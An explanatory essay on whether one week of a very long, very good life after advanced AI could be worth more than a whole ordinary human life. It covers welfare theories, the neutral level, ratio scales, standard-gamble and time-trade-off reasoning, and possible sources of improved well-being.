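# Can a very long life in an advanced-AI future be compared in value with an ordinary human life?

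## What is being compared, and what does the claim say?

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often suggest that people who live through a successful transition to it could gain very long and very good lives. By advanced AI they mean systems that surpass human ability in most fields, including science and medicine. They hope for gains such as cures for disease and the reversal of ageing, and the more speculative writers add minds with capacities that no human has had. How the value of such a life compares with that of the lives people lead now is a question about welfare, meaning how well a life, or a stretch of it, goes for the one who lives it.

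An ordinary life here means a human life of about 80 years under present conditions, worth living overall. A post-AI life means a very long and very good life that advanced AI makes possible, assuming the transition has gone well. The week claim is that one week of post-AI life is worth more to the person living it than a whole ordinary life. This is the strong form of a common thought rather than any particular author's thesis.

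### The arithmetic

Eighty years hold about 4,174 weeks (80 × 365.25 ÷ 7). Suppose that value adds up over time, so that the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its weeks. Let w stand for the welfare of the average ordinary week and v for that of the average post-AI week. An ordinary life then contains 4,174w, and the week claim, for an average week, becomes:

v > 4,174w

The value ratio, which is the welfare in a post-AI week divided by the welfare in an average ordinary week (w), has to exceed 4,174. Because w averages over weeks of illness and boredom as well as the best ones, a person's best ordinary week is already above w, and the post-AI week has to exceed that best week by a smaller factor. The post-AI week is a calendar week, and a mind that ran faster than a human one might fit more experience into it.

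Both v and w are measured upward from the neutral level, the level of welfare at which a stretch of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If a good ordinary week is worth 100 points, a post-AI week must be worth more than 208,700 points for the inequality to hold against a life that averages 50 points a week. Against a life that averages 0.02 points a week, which is barely worth living, it needs only about 84 points, less than one good ordinary week. The inequality can therefore hold either because post-AI weeks are superb or because ordinary weeks are nearly worthless, and people who make the claim mean only the first.

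### Longer, better, or both

People who praise the post-AI life often fail to distinguish three claims: that it would have more years of the same quality, that its years would be better, and that it would have both more years and better ones. The table works through some invented cases, again assuming that value adds up. The figure of 1,400 years is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), of life expectancy once medicine has eliminated ageing.

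| Post-AI life | Whole life, in ordinary lives | One week, in average ordinary weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, ordinary quality | 17.5 | 1 |
| 80 years, ten times the quality | 10 | 10 |
| 1,400 years, ten times the quality | 175 | 10 |
| 1,400 years, at the threshold of the week claim | about 73,000 | 4,174 |

Extra years raise the value of the whole life but not the value of a week. So a person could accept that a post-AI life would be worth many ordinary ones, only because it would be longer, and still have no reason to accept the claim about the week.

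Bostrom's models treat length and quality of life separately. He begins with length only, then adds one weight for the quality of life before advanced AI and another for the quality after it. In one version, the second weight is twice the first. He also considers a life 1,000 or 10,000 times better, to show that such large numbers would change his results about timing only a little. He assumes these figures rather than deriving them. The week claim is true at 10,000 but not at 1,000, where a post-AI week is worth about nineteen ordinary years.

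Nikola Jurkovic's essay *Mourning a life without AI* considers a future life that is both longer and better. Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will kill everyone within 20 years, but he also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years and have "something close to the best possible lives". He concludes that his expected lifespan is billions of years and that his expected lifetime happiness is extremely high. Expected lifespan can be calculated from a probability and a number of years, but expected happiness also requires a measure of how good those years would be, which he does not give.

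### Where the idea comes from

The best-known picture of such a life is Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short piece of fiction that he has since revised several times. In it, a possible future self of the reader writes to describe that life and ask for help in bringing it about. The sender describes three transformations that lead there: securing life against ageing and death, expanding the mind, and raising well-being. The sender asks the reader to recall a moment of bliss, then says that this moment is no closer to utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the actual sun.

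In a version of the letter dated 2010, the sender says that if the climb from base to peak in a human life is eight kilometres, the climb to utopia is a million light-years. Read literally, that is a ratio of about 10<sup>18</sup>, far more than the week claim requires. But nobody has said how much welfare a kilometre stands for, and the image does not appear in the 2020 revision.

The sender comes closest to the week claim in a passage about a rain of wonderful feeling: "One drop would justify and set right a human life". This is a different claim. Justifying a life means making it worth having lived, hardships included, and an event could do that without containing more welfare than the life did. The letter is also weak evidence about magnitudes, because its sender is invented. But the sender also reports ideas that can form only on top of very wide experience, which complicates the table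 above. If that is right, the best weeks may be possible only in a long life, and length would then matter to the week claim through its effect on quality.

In *Actually possible*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. People picture concrete utopias in specific, human-scale terms, such as property in common, no illness, or, for one friend of his, a giant pile of pizza and video games all day. Carlsmith worries that these are too small, and borrows Bostrom's comparison to great apes who wonder whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Sublime utopias are presented as exceeding what we can picture, and he counts Bostrom's letter as the best example he has met. Their weakness is that the more sublime they become, the less content they have. His remedy is to start from the best moments people have had and extrapolate in the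 same direction.

The distinction matters for the week claim because each kind of utopia raises a different problem for it. Readers can judge how much better each week of a concrete utopia would be, but a life with no illness and good company hardly seems 4,174 times as good as the present average. A sublime utopia might be that good, but its description gives readers very little to check this against.

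### What would count as welfare

An estimate of v also presupposes some account of what welfare consists in. Derek Parfit sorted these accounts into three kinds in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Chris Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020) says this classification has become standard. All three kinds concern what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to things like clean water, which benefit people by causing other things that are good for them.

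On the pleasure theory, or hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. If pleasure is a single kind of feeling, a post-AI week could in principle contain far more intense pleasure, and Bostrom's future self speaks of pleasure as an ingredient stored in silos. Parfit doubted that there is any such feeling, since quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share one. He preferred to explain pleasure and pain in terms of desire, so that a pain is worse the more unwanted it is at the time. Heathwood recounts a supporting case in which people who have taken certain drugs report that their sensations are unchanged but that they no longer dislike them. On Parfit's version, a ratio of 4,174 would compare how strongly people want their experiences while having them, and technology might raise it by changing only those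 desires.

On the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. It is hard to apply this to a post-AI life because the person's wants then may differ from their wants now, and we have to choose which to use. Parfit argued for scoring each possible life by the desires the person would have in it. Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* and are glad all evening that you didn't go to a party. If you had gone, you might have been just as glad that you hadn't stayed in. If the preferences you actually have determined which evening was better, each evening would be better than the other.

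Heathwood challenges this with a case called the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing what you left. Far more of your desires would be satisfied in the new life than are satisfied now. Heathwood suspects that very few people with decent lives would even consider the offer. A post-AI life that reshaped a person's wants would have the same structure, and it would score very highly by Parfit's rule. The parallel is imperfect, since the billionaire also forbids you ever to see your family and friends again, and some of the reluctance surely comes from that.

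On the objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship and achievement. A mind that had read every book in every library would do well on knowledge, but achievement might become scarcer if machines did every task better. Parfit also discussed a view that combined subjective and objective elements.

An example from Jurkovic shows how differently the theories can value the same week. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one, and he expects that after advanced AI he could instead enter a perfect simulation of doing so. To him it would not be the same. If the simulation felt exactly like the real thing, there would be no loss under hedonism. There would be a loss under the desire theory, because he wants a real family, and under a list that includes parenthood. *Book Review: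 Deep Utopia*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, raises the same problem for engineered happiness. People in utopia could have their brains altered to feel bliss and deep meaning at will, and some would still call it cheating. Engineered bliss is probably the most direct way to reach a very large ratio, and the choice of theory makes the most difference there.

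### What kind of scale the claim needs

Numbers can carry more or less information, depending on the scale behind them.

- An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing else. The finishing places in a race show who came in ahead of whom, but the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour.
- An interval scale also makes differences meaningful. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30. Yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only a convention; in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
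- A ratio scale has a zero that is not a convention. A bag of 10 kilograms weighs twice as much as one of 5, and it still does in pounds.

The week claim is only that one thing is better than another, which requires no more than a ranking. But anyone who reaches it by adding up the value of weeks needs a ratio scale, with the neutral level as its zero. Suppose an ordinary week scores 1 and a post-AI week scores 5,000. An ordinary life of 4,174 weeks then scores 4,174, so the single post-AI week is better. An interval scale allows us to move the zero down by one point, which adds 1 to each week's score. The ordinary life then scores 8,348 and the post-AI week 5,001, so the ordinary life is better, even though nothing about either life has changed. Bostrom's "twice as good" and "10,000 times better" also make sense only if there is a fixed zero.

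### How the comparison might fail

The week claim might be false because the two lives can be compared on a scale but the ratio is only 50, for example. Carlsmith guesses that visions of utopia could oversell in this way because humans may not, or cannot, value things very different in depth and intensity from what they have now, however large the range of possible minds. A ratio of 50 would still answer the question. But the comparison might also fail to produce any ratio, which could happen in four ways.

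- There may be no common scale. We might be able to rank the weeks within each life, and even to rank one life above the other, without any unit of welfare that applies to both.
- The lives may be incomparable, which is to say that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Then even the ranking is missing. If the goods of a post-AI life are unlike any on our present lists, this is a serious possibility.
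- We may be unable to know. There may be a correct ratio that only someone who had lived both lives could judge. Bostrom's future self is in that position, and complains that words for human happiness, applied to utopia, are like arrows shot at the moon.
- The good may not be ours. The sender of the letter hopes that the reader will become the sender, as a seed becomes a flower. If so much changes on the way that the one who arrives is someone else, or cares about nothing the reader cares about, the week may be as good as the letter promises for whoever lives it, and the reader may gain little or nothing from it.

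## What would make "a thousand times better" a meaningful number?

Saying that one life is a thousand times better than another is meaningful only if the scale of value has a zero point and a unit that stays the same size throughout. People who call a post-AI life a thousand times better rarely specify either.

The zero is the neutral level. Suppose we score the quality of lives from 0 to 100, and give an ordinary life 50 and a post-AI life 90. If N is the score at the neutral level, the value ratio, year for year, is:

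(90 − N) ÷ (50 − N)

Suppose an ordinary life scores 50, a post-AI life scores 90, and a life scoring N has zero value for the person living it. The ratio of the two lives' values is 1.8 if N is 0, 9 if N is 45, and about 4,000 if N is 49.99. The post-AI life is 40 points better in all three cases, so the ratio changes only because N does. A ratio of 1,000 requires an N of about 49.96. If N is 50, the ordinary life has zero value and the ratio is undefined. If N is above 50, an ordinary life is bad for the person living it, and "times better" no longer makes sense.

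So on a scale that stops at 100, a ratio in the thousands implies that ordinary lives are barely worth living. If N is 0, the post-AI score would have to be 50,000 for the ratio to be 1,000.

### Where the neutral level lies

Researchers who study self-reported well-being need a neutral level to compare a programme that saves lives with one that makes lives happier. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of a person who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving that person is worth 60 points if the neutral level is 5 (2 points a year for 30 years), but 150 if it is 2.

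They also collected eight survey estimates of the neutral level, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10 and average 2.82. The table shows six of them, and its last column applies each estimate to the two lives above, rescaled to 5 and 9.

| What the survey asked about | Neutral level | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 1.9 |
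| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 2.1 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 2.3 |
| The level at which people would prefer being alive to being dead | 2.49 | 2.6 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | none |
| The lowest level acceptable for living an extra year | 6.05 | none |

Five of these six surveys had about 100 respondents or fewer, and the answers vary partly because the questions differed. Still, the positive ratios all lie between 1.9 and 2.6. Such surveys can't be used to determine N to within a few thousandths of a point, the precision a ratio of 1,000 would require on this scale.

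Dupret and Plant don't think that averaging the answers is enough to establish the neutral level. One reason to put it at 5 is that someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has zero welfare. But many people report less than 5, and it seems wrong that extending their lives would be bad for them. The problem with 0 is that no life could then be bad, even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant suggest that the right level may depend on what welfare is. For a hedonist, it is the point at which a person is neither happy nor unhappy overall. If welfare is people's own judgement of their lives, each person may be entitled to set the level.

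Philosophers have tried to define the neutral level without a survey. Parfit wrote that a good life is better than nothing, and Campbell Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, asks what "nothing" could be. If the ketchup has run out and someone offers you vinegar for your chips, "better than nothing" means better than plain chips. Similarly, the last years of a life are better than nothing if the life is better with them than without them. But if we take away the whole life, there is no shorter life left to compare it with.

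One possibility is to compare the life with never having existed. Brown doubts that this comparison makes sense, because a person who never exists has no life that could be better or worse for them. He also points out that someone could have a wretched life without being worse off than if they had never been born.

Another option is to call a life neutral when the good in it exactly balances the bad. This is natural for a hedonist, but some hedonists hold that pain counts for more than pleasure. Suppose it counts double. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain scores −4, while a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain scores −3. If we compare only the amounts of pleasure and pain, the first life is good and the second is bad, even though the first is worse.

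Taking an empty life as the zero avoids this problem. The usual example is a whole life spent in a coma, without pleasure or pain. Some people would call that life bad, and others think being alive is good in itself, whatever the life contains. If the second group were right, every week of either life would gain the same bonus, which would pull the value ratio towards 1. Andrew Y. Lee argues against such a bonus in *The Neutrality of Life*. He says any version of it implies either that a good human life is worse than a very long one with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods in it, or that a very short life of pure suffering is worth living.

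The definition that best suits the week claim is John Broome's, in *A Life Worth Living* (2004), which concerns stretches of life. He defines the neutral level for extending a life as the level at which living on is exactly as good for the person as not living on. The baseline is the life so far, so Brown's puzzle about whole lives does not arise. However, Brown shows that definitions based on how a life's value changes over time do not fit every theory of welfare. For instance, if a life is only as good as its average moment, a life of steady pleasure gets no better as it gets longer, so such a definition would class it as neutral.

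To judge whether it is good to create a new person, Broome uses a different level, which he sets above the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it (Bykvist 2007). Mistakenly using this higher level as the zero would inflate the value ratio.

Even if people agreed on a neutral level, setting it at zero might be a convention, as it is for the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale. Brown leaves this question open, though he finds it natural to associate neutrality with nothingness, and nothingness with zero.

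### Why a zero is not enough

Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes a team storing cubic packages of different sizes. One member asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer, because "twice as big" could refer to edge length, face area or volume.

Her example can be adapted to a factor of a thousand. A cube with ten times the edge length of another has a hundred times the face area and a thousand times the volume. Everyone agrees which cube is bigger and what a cube of size zero would be, but the ratio of their sizes is 10, 100 or 1,000 depending on whether we measure edge length, face area or volume. If welfare is like this, one person could call a post-AI life ten times better and another a thousand times better without disagreeing about anything in that life.

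We need a reason to treat one step up in welfare as equal to another. Greaves considers some that do not involve gambles. If hedonism is true, we could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, if there are finitely many. Or happiness might depend on something physical that we could measure, such as how often neurons of a certain type fire. Nobody has established that either approach would work. We could also look for parts of a life that contribute to its value independently of one another, and use one part to measure another. Health economists do something like this when they ask people to trade years of life, or safety, for better health.

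### Paying in risk and paying in years

The standard gamble uses risk to measure the value of a health state. In the version Han Bleichrodt (2002) describes in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, a person compares living for some years in poor health with a gamble that gives the same number of years in full health with probability p, and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person is indifferent between the two. If death scores 0 and full health scores 1, that value of p is the score for poor health. Economists use such scores as weights for quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), so if a person is indifferent at 0.7, ten years in that state count as seven QALYs.

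To apply this to a post-AI life, let the ordinary life take the place of poor health. Give the ordinary life a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and let V be the value of the post-AI life. A person who is indifferent between an ordinary life for certain and a gamble with death risk d must then satisfy:

1 = (1 − d) × V + d × 0, so V = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

Someone who accepts a risk of up to 10% values the post-AI life at 1.1 ordinary lives. If the highest risk they would accept is two thirds, the value is 3 ordinary lives. At 99% it is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000.

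This V is the value of the whole post-AI life, including its length. The week claim is about the value of each week, so it requires a much larger V. If a post-AI life lasts 1,400 years and is at the threshold of the week claim, each of its 73,000 weeks is worth an ordinary life, and a person should accept any risk of death up to about 99.9986% to get it. Adults risk only the years they have left, so a 40-year-old who expects to reach 80 and would accept a risk of up to 99% values the post-AI life at 100 times those 40 years, or 50 ordinary lives.

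The time trade-off replaces the risk with a sacrifice of years. Bleichrodt's version asks how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. If seven healthy years match ten in poor health, the score for poor health is again 0.7. For our comparison, let w be the welfare in an ordinary year and v the welfare in a post-AI year. If 80 ordinary years are exactly as good as t post-AI years, then:

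80 × w = t × v, so v ÷ w = 80 ÷ t

A person who would exchange 80 ordinary years for no fewer than 40 post-AI years has a value ratio of 2. If 8 years are enough, the ratio is 10, and if a single week is enough, it is 4,174. The week claim therefore amounts to a time trade-off with no gamble, in which the person would do better to give up an entire ordinary life for seven days. For our 40-year-old, who would give up only 40 years for that week, the ratio would be about 2,087.

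The formula assumes that every year counts equally. If later years add less than earlier ones, giving them up is a smaller sacrifice than the formula implies, so the time trade-off overstates the ratio.

### What people say they would risk

Nobody seems to have run a proper survey of standard gambles for a post-AI life, but there are anecdotes. Anders Sandberg, who has written widely about human enhancement, shared one in *Exhuman questions*, a thread on a science-fiction role-playing game forum, where he posted as Arenamontanus. A typical coffee-break question at his institute was what probability of dying people would accept if survival meant becoming an immensely powerful and enlightened posthuman. Most would accept no more than about 10%. Even fairly radical transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) gave this answer, although they believed a posthuman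 life could be amazingly better than ours. A few people would accept something like 99%.

In a 2008 Econlib blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan offered readers a similar gamble, in which you either live forever at your current age or die at once, painlessly. He thought standard theory and evidence that happiness stays fairly flat over time together implied he should accept a tiny chance of immortality, but he could not easily say he would accept less than a one-in-three chance. By the formula, everlasting life is then worth no more to him than about three times the rest of his ordinary life.

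His readers' answers varied widely. One would take a 5% chance of immortality, which implies a value of 20, while another would accept hardly more than a 5% risk of death, which implies 1.05. A 25-year-old's answer depended on the kind of immortality. He wanted at least an even chance of perpetual youth with the usual accidents, while a 10% chance of near-indestructibility would probably do. He would refuse at any odds if it meant he could never die at all.

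Nikola Jurkovic describes a third case in *Mourning a life without AI*. He imagines a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. He does not say what happens in the remaining 25%. If his life carries on as before, pressing the button breaks even when 0.15 × V + 0.25 = 1, where V is the value of the utopia measured in ordinary lives, so the utopia has to be worth five of them. Jurkovic clearly thinks it would be worth far more, since he calls the expected value extremely positive compared with a normal life, though he would still be very scared to press the button.

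These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that value simply adds up over time. Suppose the posthuman life offered at Sandberg's coffee break lasts 1,400 years, or 17.5 ordinary lives. Someone who accepts at most a 10% risk to get it values it at 1.1 ordinary lives. If value adds up, each posthuman year is then worth about a sixteenth of an ordinary one. No one who calls such a life amazing can believe that, so either value does not add up in this way or the gamble measures something other than the value of the life.

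### Does a gamble measure goodness?

A person's attitude to risk might give the number a meaning. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from a person's ranking of outcomes, as long as the ranking covers gambles as well as certain outcomes and meets some conditions. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. And if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

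If the ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so that the person always ranks gambles by their expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers form only an interval scale, and the zero in the standard gamble comes from the assumption that death is neutral.

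Whether utility measures how good an outcome is, however, is a separate question. Suppose two people agree that a post-AI life would contain nine times the welfare of an ordinary one. One ranks gambles by expected welfare and accepts a risk of death of up to about 89%. The other, who is more cautious, ranks them by the expected square root of welfare. Since the square root of nine is three, that person accepts a risk of at most about 67%, and a researcher who applied the formula to that answer would report a ratio of 3. Caplan might likewise think a post-AI life would contain nine times the welfare, even though the formula gives a lower ratio for his answer.

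Broome calls the view that rules this out Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. On this view, the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected good. If that is true, and the gamble concerns only the person's own good, the cautious person is making a mistake by turning down a gamble that is better for them than an ordinary life, even with its 80% risk of death.

The best-known objection comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who raised it against John Harsanyi's use of utility to defend utilitarianism. As Greaves explains, the theorem guarantees that utility puts outcomes in the right order of goodness, but the square root or cube of utility would give the same order. The theorem therefore doesn't show that differences in utility match differences in welfare. Sen thought he could judge differences in welfare by introspection, without thinking about gambles.

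Greaves replies that the objection assumes welfare already has definite steps of its own. She doubts that words like "well-being" were ever that precise, at least before decision theory. She compares well-being to mass in physics. Einstein's theory distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and there may be no fact about which one Newton's followers meant. A physicist can choose one and say so. Similarly, she argues, Harsanyi was free to make "well-being" precise by tying it to utility.

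Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992), he explains that he supports Bernoulli's hypothesis in a different way, by bringing together how we weigh good across people, times and uncertain outcomes. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), he argues that the relation "better for this person than" meets the conditions of expected utility theory.

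If Greaves is right, Bernoulli's hypothesis can give "a thousand times better" a clear meaning. It would mean that, considering only the person's own good, a risk of death just under 99.9% is worth taking to get the better life. This clarity is useful, but it comes from choosing a meaning, and someone who measures differences in value another way can reasonably choose a different one.

The hypothesis also concerns what is better for a person, while the anecdotes record what people say they would choose. People depart from expected utility in well-documented ways, and Bleichrodt describes two of them. People treat the certain option as their starting point and weigh losses from it more heavily than gains, so they demand a higher chance of survival than they otherwise would. They also tend to give too little weight to probabilities above about 0.35 and too much to those below it.

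In Bleichrodt's illustration, a person treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%. If that person required a 70% chance of survival, they would seem to value the post-AI life at 1.4 ordinary lives, when the true figure was 1.8. A person who accepts a 1% chance of survival may be making the opposite error. If they treat it as 5%, they value the post-AI life at 20 ordinary lives rather than 100. Caplan's one third is close to the point where people switch from overestimating chances to underestimating them, so this distortion hardly affects his answer, though loss aversion still might.

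The results also depend on the method. Bleichrodt reports that standard gambles consistently give higher scores to poor health than time trade-offs do. In our comparison, the gamble would therefore give a smaller ratio than the trade-off. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* compares the standard gamble with a method in which neither option is certain. The two methods should agree if people follow expected utility theory, but the standard gamble gave substantially higher scores.

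### Disbelief, caution, or something else

Do people who refuse large risks not really believe in large ratios? Caplan's own first explanation was that the people he cares about would suffer far more from his death than they would gain from his immortality. We can add this to the formula. Let g be the weight he gives to their loss, measured in units of his own remaining life. Then:

V = (1 + d × g) ÷ (1 − d)

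If their loss matters to him as much as his own remaining life does (g = 1), accepting a risk of two thirds implies a V of 5 instead of 3. But for someone who accepts a risk of only 10%, a V of 1,000 would require a g of 8,990, and few people give anyone's grief that much weight. Caplan also says that he would not be enthusiastic about a 50-50 chance even if he were entirely selfish.

Ordinary caution does not explain the gap either. Under the square-root rule, the 10% answer implies a ratio of 1.2. For that answer to be consistent with a V of 1,000, a person would have to care nine times as much about going from death to one ordinary life as about going from one ordinary life to a thousand.

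That may sound absurd, but the alternatives have problems too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describes someone with one year left to live. They can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years of life with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise kills them at once. The exchange looks worthwhile, and so does each further exchange on the same terms. After about 4,600 exchanges, the chance of survival is 1% and the prize is 10<sup>4,600</sup> years. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of choice is either timid, sometimes recommending against a small risk however large the prize, or reckless, sometimes recommending almost certain disaster for a small chance of a large enough prize. A person who would never risk more than 10% is timid in this sense, so they may be sincere about "a thousand times better", though timidity, like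 recklessness, is uncomfortable to accept.

A simpler explanation is that people expect a better offer. Someone replying to Sandberg asked why anyone would take a 90% risk now if ten more years of research would improve the odds, and Sandberg agreed that changing probabilities complicate the decision. Suppose a person who declines has a 90% chance of getting the same posthuman life safely later. Declining is then worth at least 0.9 × V, so a risk above 10% isn't justified, however large V is. Transhumanists in particular might expect such a chance. But this explanation cannot account for Caplan's answer or Jurkovic's fear, because both compare the gamble with an ordinary life.

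The cautious answers are therefore poor evidence that people disbelieve in large ratios. Jurkovic clearly believes in one and is frightened anyway. But the bold answers don't support the week claim either. The few people at Sandberg's institute who would accept a 99% risk valued the posthuman life at about 100 ordinary lives. Over 1,400 years, that makes each week worth about six ordinary ones. If we square the 100 to allow for caution, each week is worth about 570 ordinary ones, still far below 4,174. Sandberg does not say whether any of them would have accepted a higher risk.

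## How much better than an ordinary life could a life be?

A post-AI week might be better than an ordinary one because it contains less illness and deprivation, more good moments, stronger pleasures or new kinds of good. The mind living it might also run faster. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how close most of these improvements could each come to the ratio of 4,174 that the week claim needs.

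### Health and plenty

Removing illness is the easiest improvement to measure. Raising someone's health from 0.7 to 1 on the QALY scale makes each year about 1.4 times as valuable. For better health alone to make each year 4,174 times as valuable, ordinary health would have to score 0.00024, which is hardly better than being dead.

Patients often put the gain lower still. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a study in which 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 were asked how much time they would give up for a shorter life in excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Someone who would give up exactly one month in twelve values eleven healthy months as much as twelve in their present health, so each healthy month is worth 12/11, or about 1.09, present months. For more than two thirds of these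 frail patients, then, a complete cure would apparently have made life at most about 9% better. Fear of death may have made some reluctant to trade away any time, in which case the true gain was larger. People also adapt to poor health. Most people with paraplegia find their lives worth living, though many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live with it.

Ending poverty, loneliness and dull work might add more. If the neutral level on the survey's 0 to 10 scale is 2.82, the average estimate, then moving from 5 to 10 multiplies welfare by about 3.3. The scale stops at 10, so it cannot measure anything better than what respondents count as a perfect life.

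### More good moments

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how conscious minds running on computers could get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Such minds might spend more of their time feeling good. Natural selection shaped human pleasure to promote reproduction, so we enjoy food only while we are hungry, and boredom dulls most things that go on for long. Engineers could loosen these limits in a digital mind. Advanced technology could loosen them for humans too, but Shulman and Bostrom think this might cost more, and that radical changes could destroy a person's identity.

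Suppose a whole week could be as good as the best moments people have now. If *m* minutes at that peak contain as much welfare as an ordinary week, then the peak week contains 10,080 ÷ *m* times as much, because a week has 10,080 minutes. If an hour at the peak matches an ordinary week, the ratio is 168. For one peak week to match an ordinary life of 80 years, about 2.4 minutes at the peak would have to match everything good in an average week, minus everything bad.

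A few people have described experiences they valued far more than ordinary life. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If we read these remarks as time trade-offs, 40 years for three hours is a ratio of about 117,000 to 1, and ten years for five seconds is about 63 million to 1. MacAskill suspects hyperbole, and doubts that either man would have chosen to die a decade earlier to have the experience again. Russell's ecstasy also came from love for particular people, and its value may have depended on the rest of his life. A week of uninterrupted ecstasy might lack that context.

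MacAskill also cites a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. So the best moments may be much better than even the next best. But the survey did not compare these experiences with an average week, and an experience that is twice as intense is not necessarily twice as good.

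### Stronger pleasures and new goods

Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think pleasure might also go beyond anything humans can feel. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no meal or mating gains it nearly as much per second. Selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, and an engineered mind might have pleasures as intense as the worst torture. They don't estimate how many ordinary weeks such a pleasure would be worth.

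A natural objection is that pleasure reaches its maximum when it takes up all of a mind's attention. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind could contain more of this maximally intense pleasure. In his paper on posthumans, Bostrom adds that an experience that would overwhelm a human might be merely "spicy" to a posthuman. Whether the posthuman's pleasure is strong depends on what strength is. If it is the power to hold attention and drive behaviour, the pleasure is mild for the posthuman. If it is how the pleasure feels, the pleasure could be enormous, but we have no obvious way to compare the posthuman's feeling with the human's.

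Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being whose health, cognition or emotion greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He imagines a 170-year-old who has invented new art forms and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. Posthumans might also have new emotions. Children find it hard to see why adults care so much about romantic love, and adults may have the same difficulty with feelings that only posthumans could have.

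Bostrom argues that such gains would not soon run out. An extra $100 matters much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager as other people to become more musical. If further ability is still rewarding at the top of the human range, it would be odd for the rewards to stop exactly there. Bostrom bases this on anecdote and personal observation, and admits that some people may be gifted because they were unusually keen to begin with. He also says it is hard to tell whether the returns to further ability are constant, rising or falling. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect improvement beyond the human range, but it doesn't establish how many times better than an ordinary life a life could be.

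A life might be many times better than an ordinary one if several improvements multiply one another. In "No Easy Eutopia", a *Better Futures* essay, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future could be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They think personal well-being may be similar, since chronic pain or severe depression can bring an otherwise excellent life down close to the median.

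Suppose welfare is a product of factors scored from 0 to 1, and an ordinary life scores 0.5 on each. With five factors, a perfect life is 32 times as good as an ordinary one. With twelve, it is 4,096 times as good, so passing 4,174 times takes thirteen. Three factors would be enough if ordinary lives scored about 0.06 on each, but that would mean nearly everyone does badly at everything that matters.

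### A faster mind

Faster thinking alone could make the week claim true. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. The table is based on the assumption that experienced time is proportional to speed.

| Speed, relative to a human mind | Experienced time in one clock week | In ordinary lives |
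|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 years | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 0.24 |
| 4,174 | 80 years | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 19,000 years | 240 |

If a mind runs more than 4,174 times as fast as ours, one clock week contains more than an ordinary life, even if no moment is better than an average moment now. A week of experienced time at that quality would contain only as much as an ordinary week. This version of the claim is therefore about length, although most people who praise post-AI life also have its quality in mind. If experiences also improved, a mind 1,000 times as fast would need them to be only about 4.2 times as good for a clock week to match an ordinary life. But only people who could live as digital minds would benefit from such speeds.

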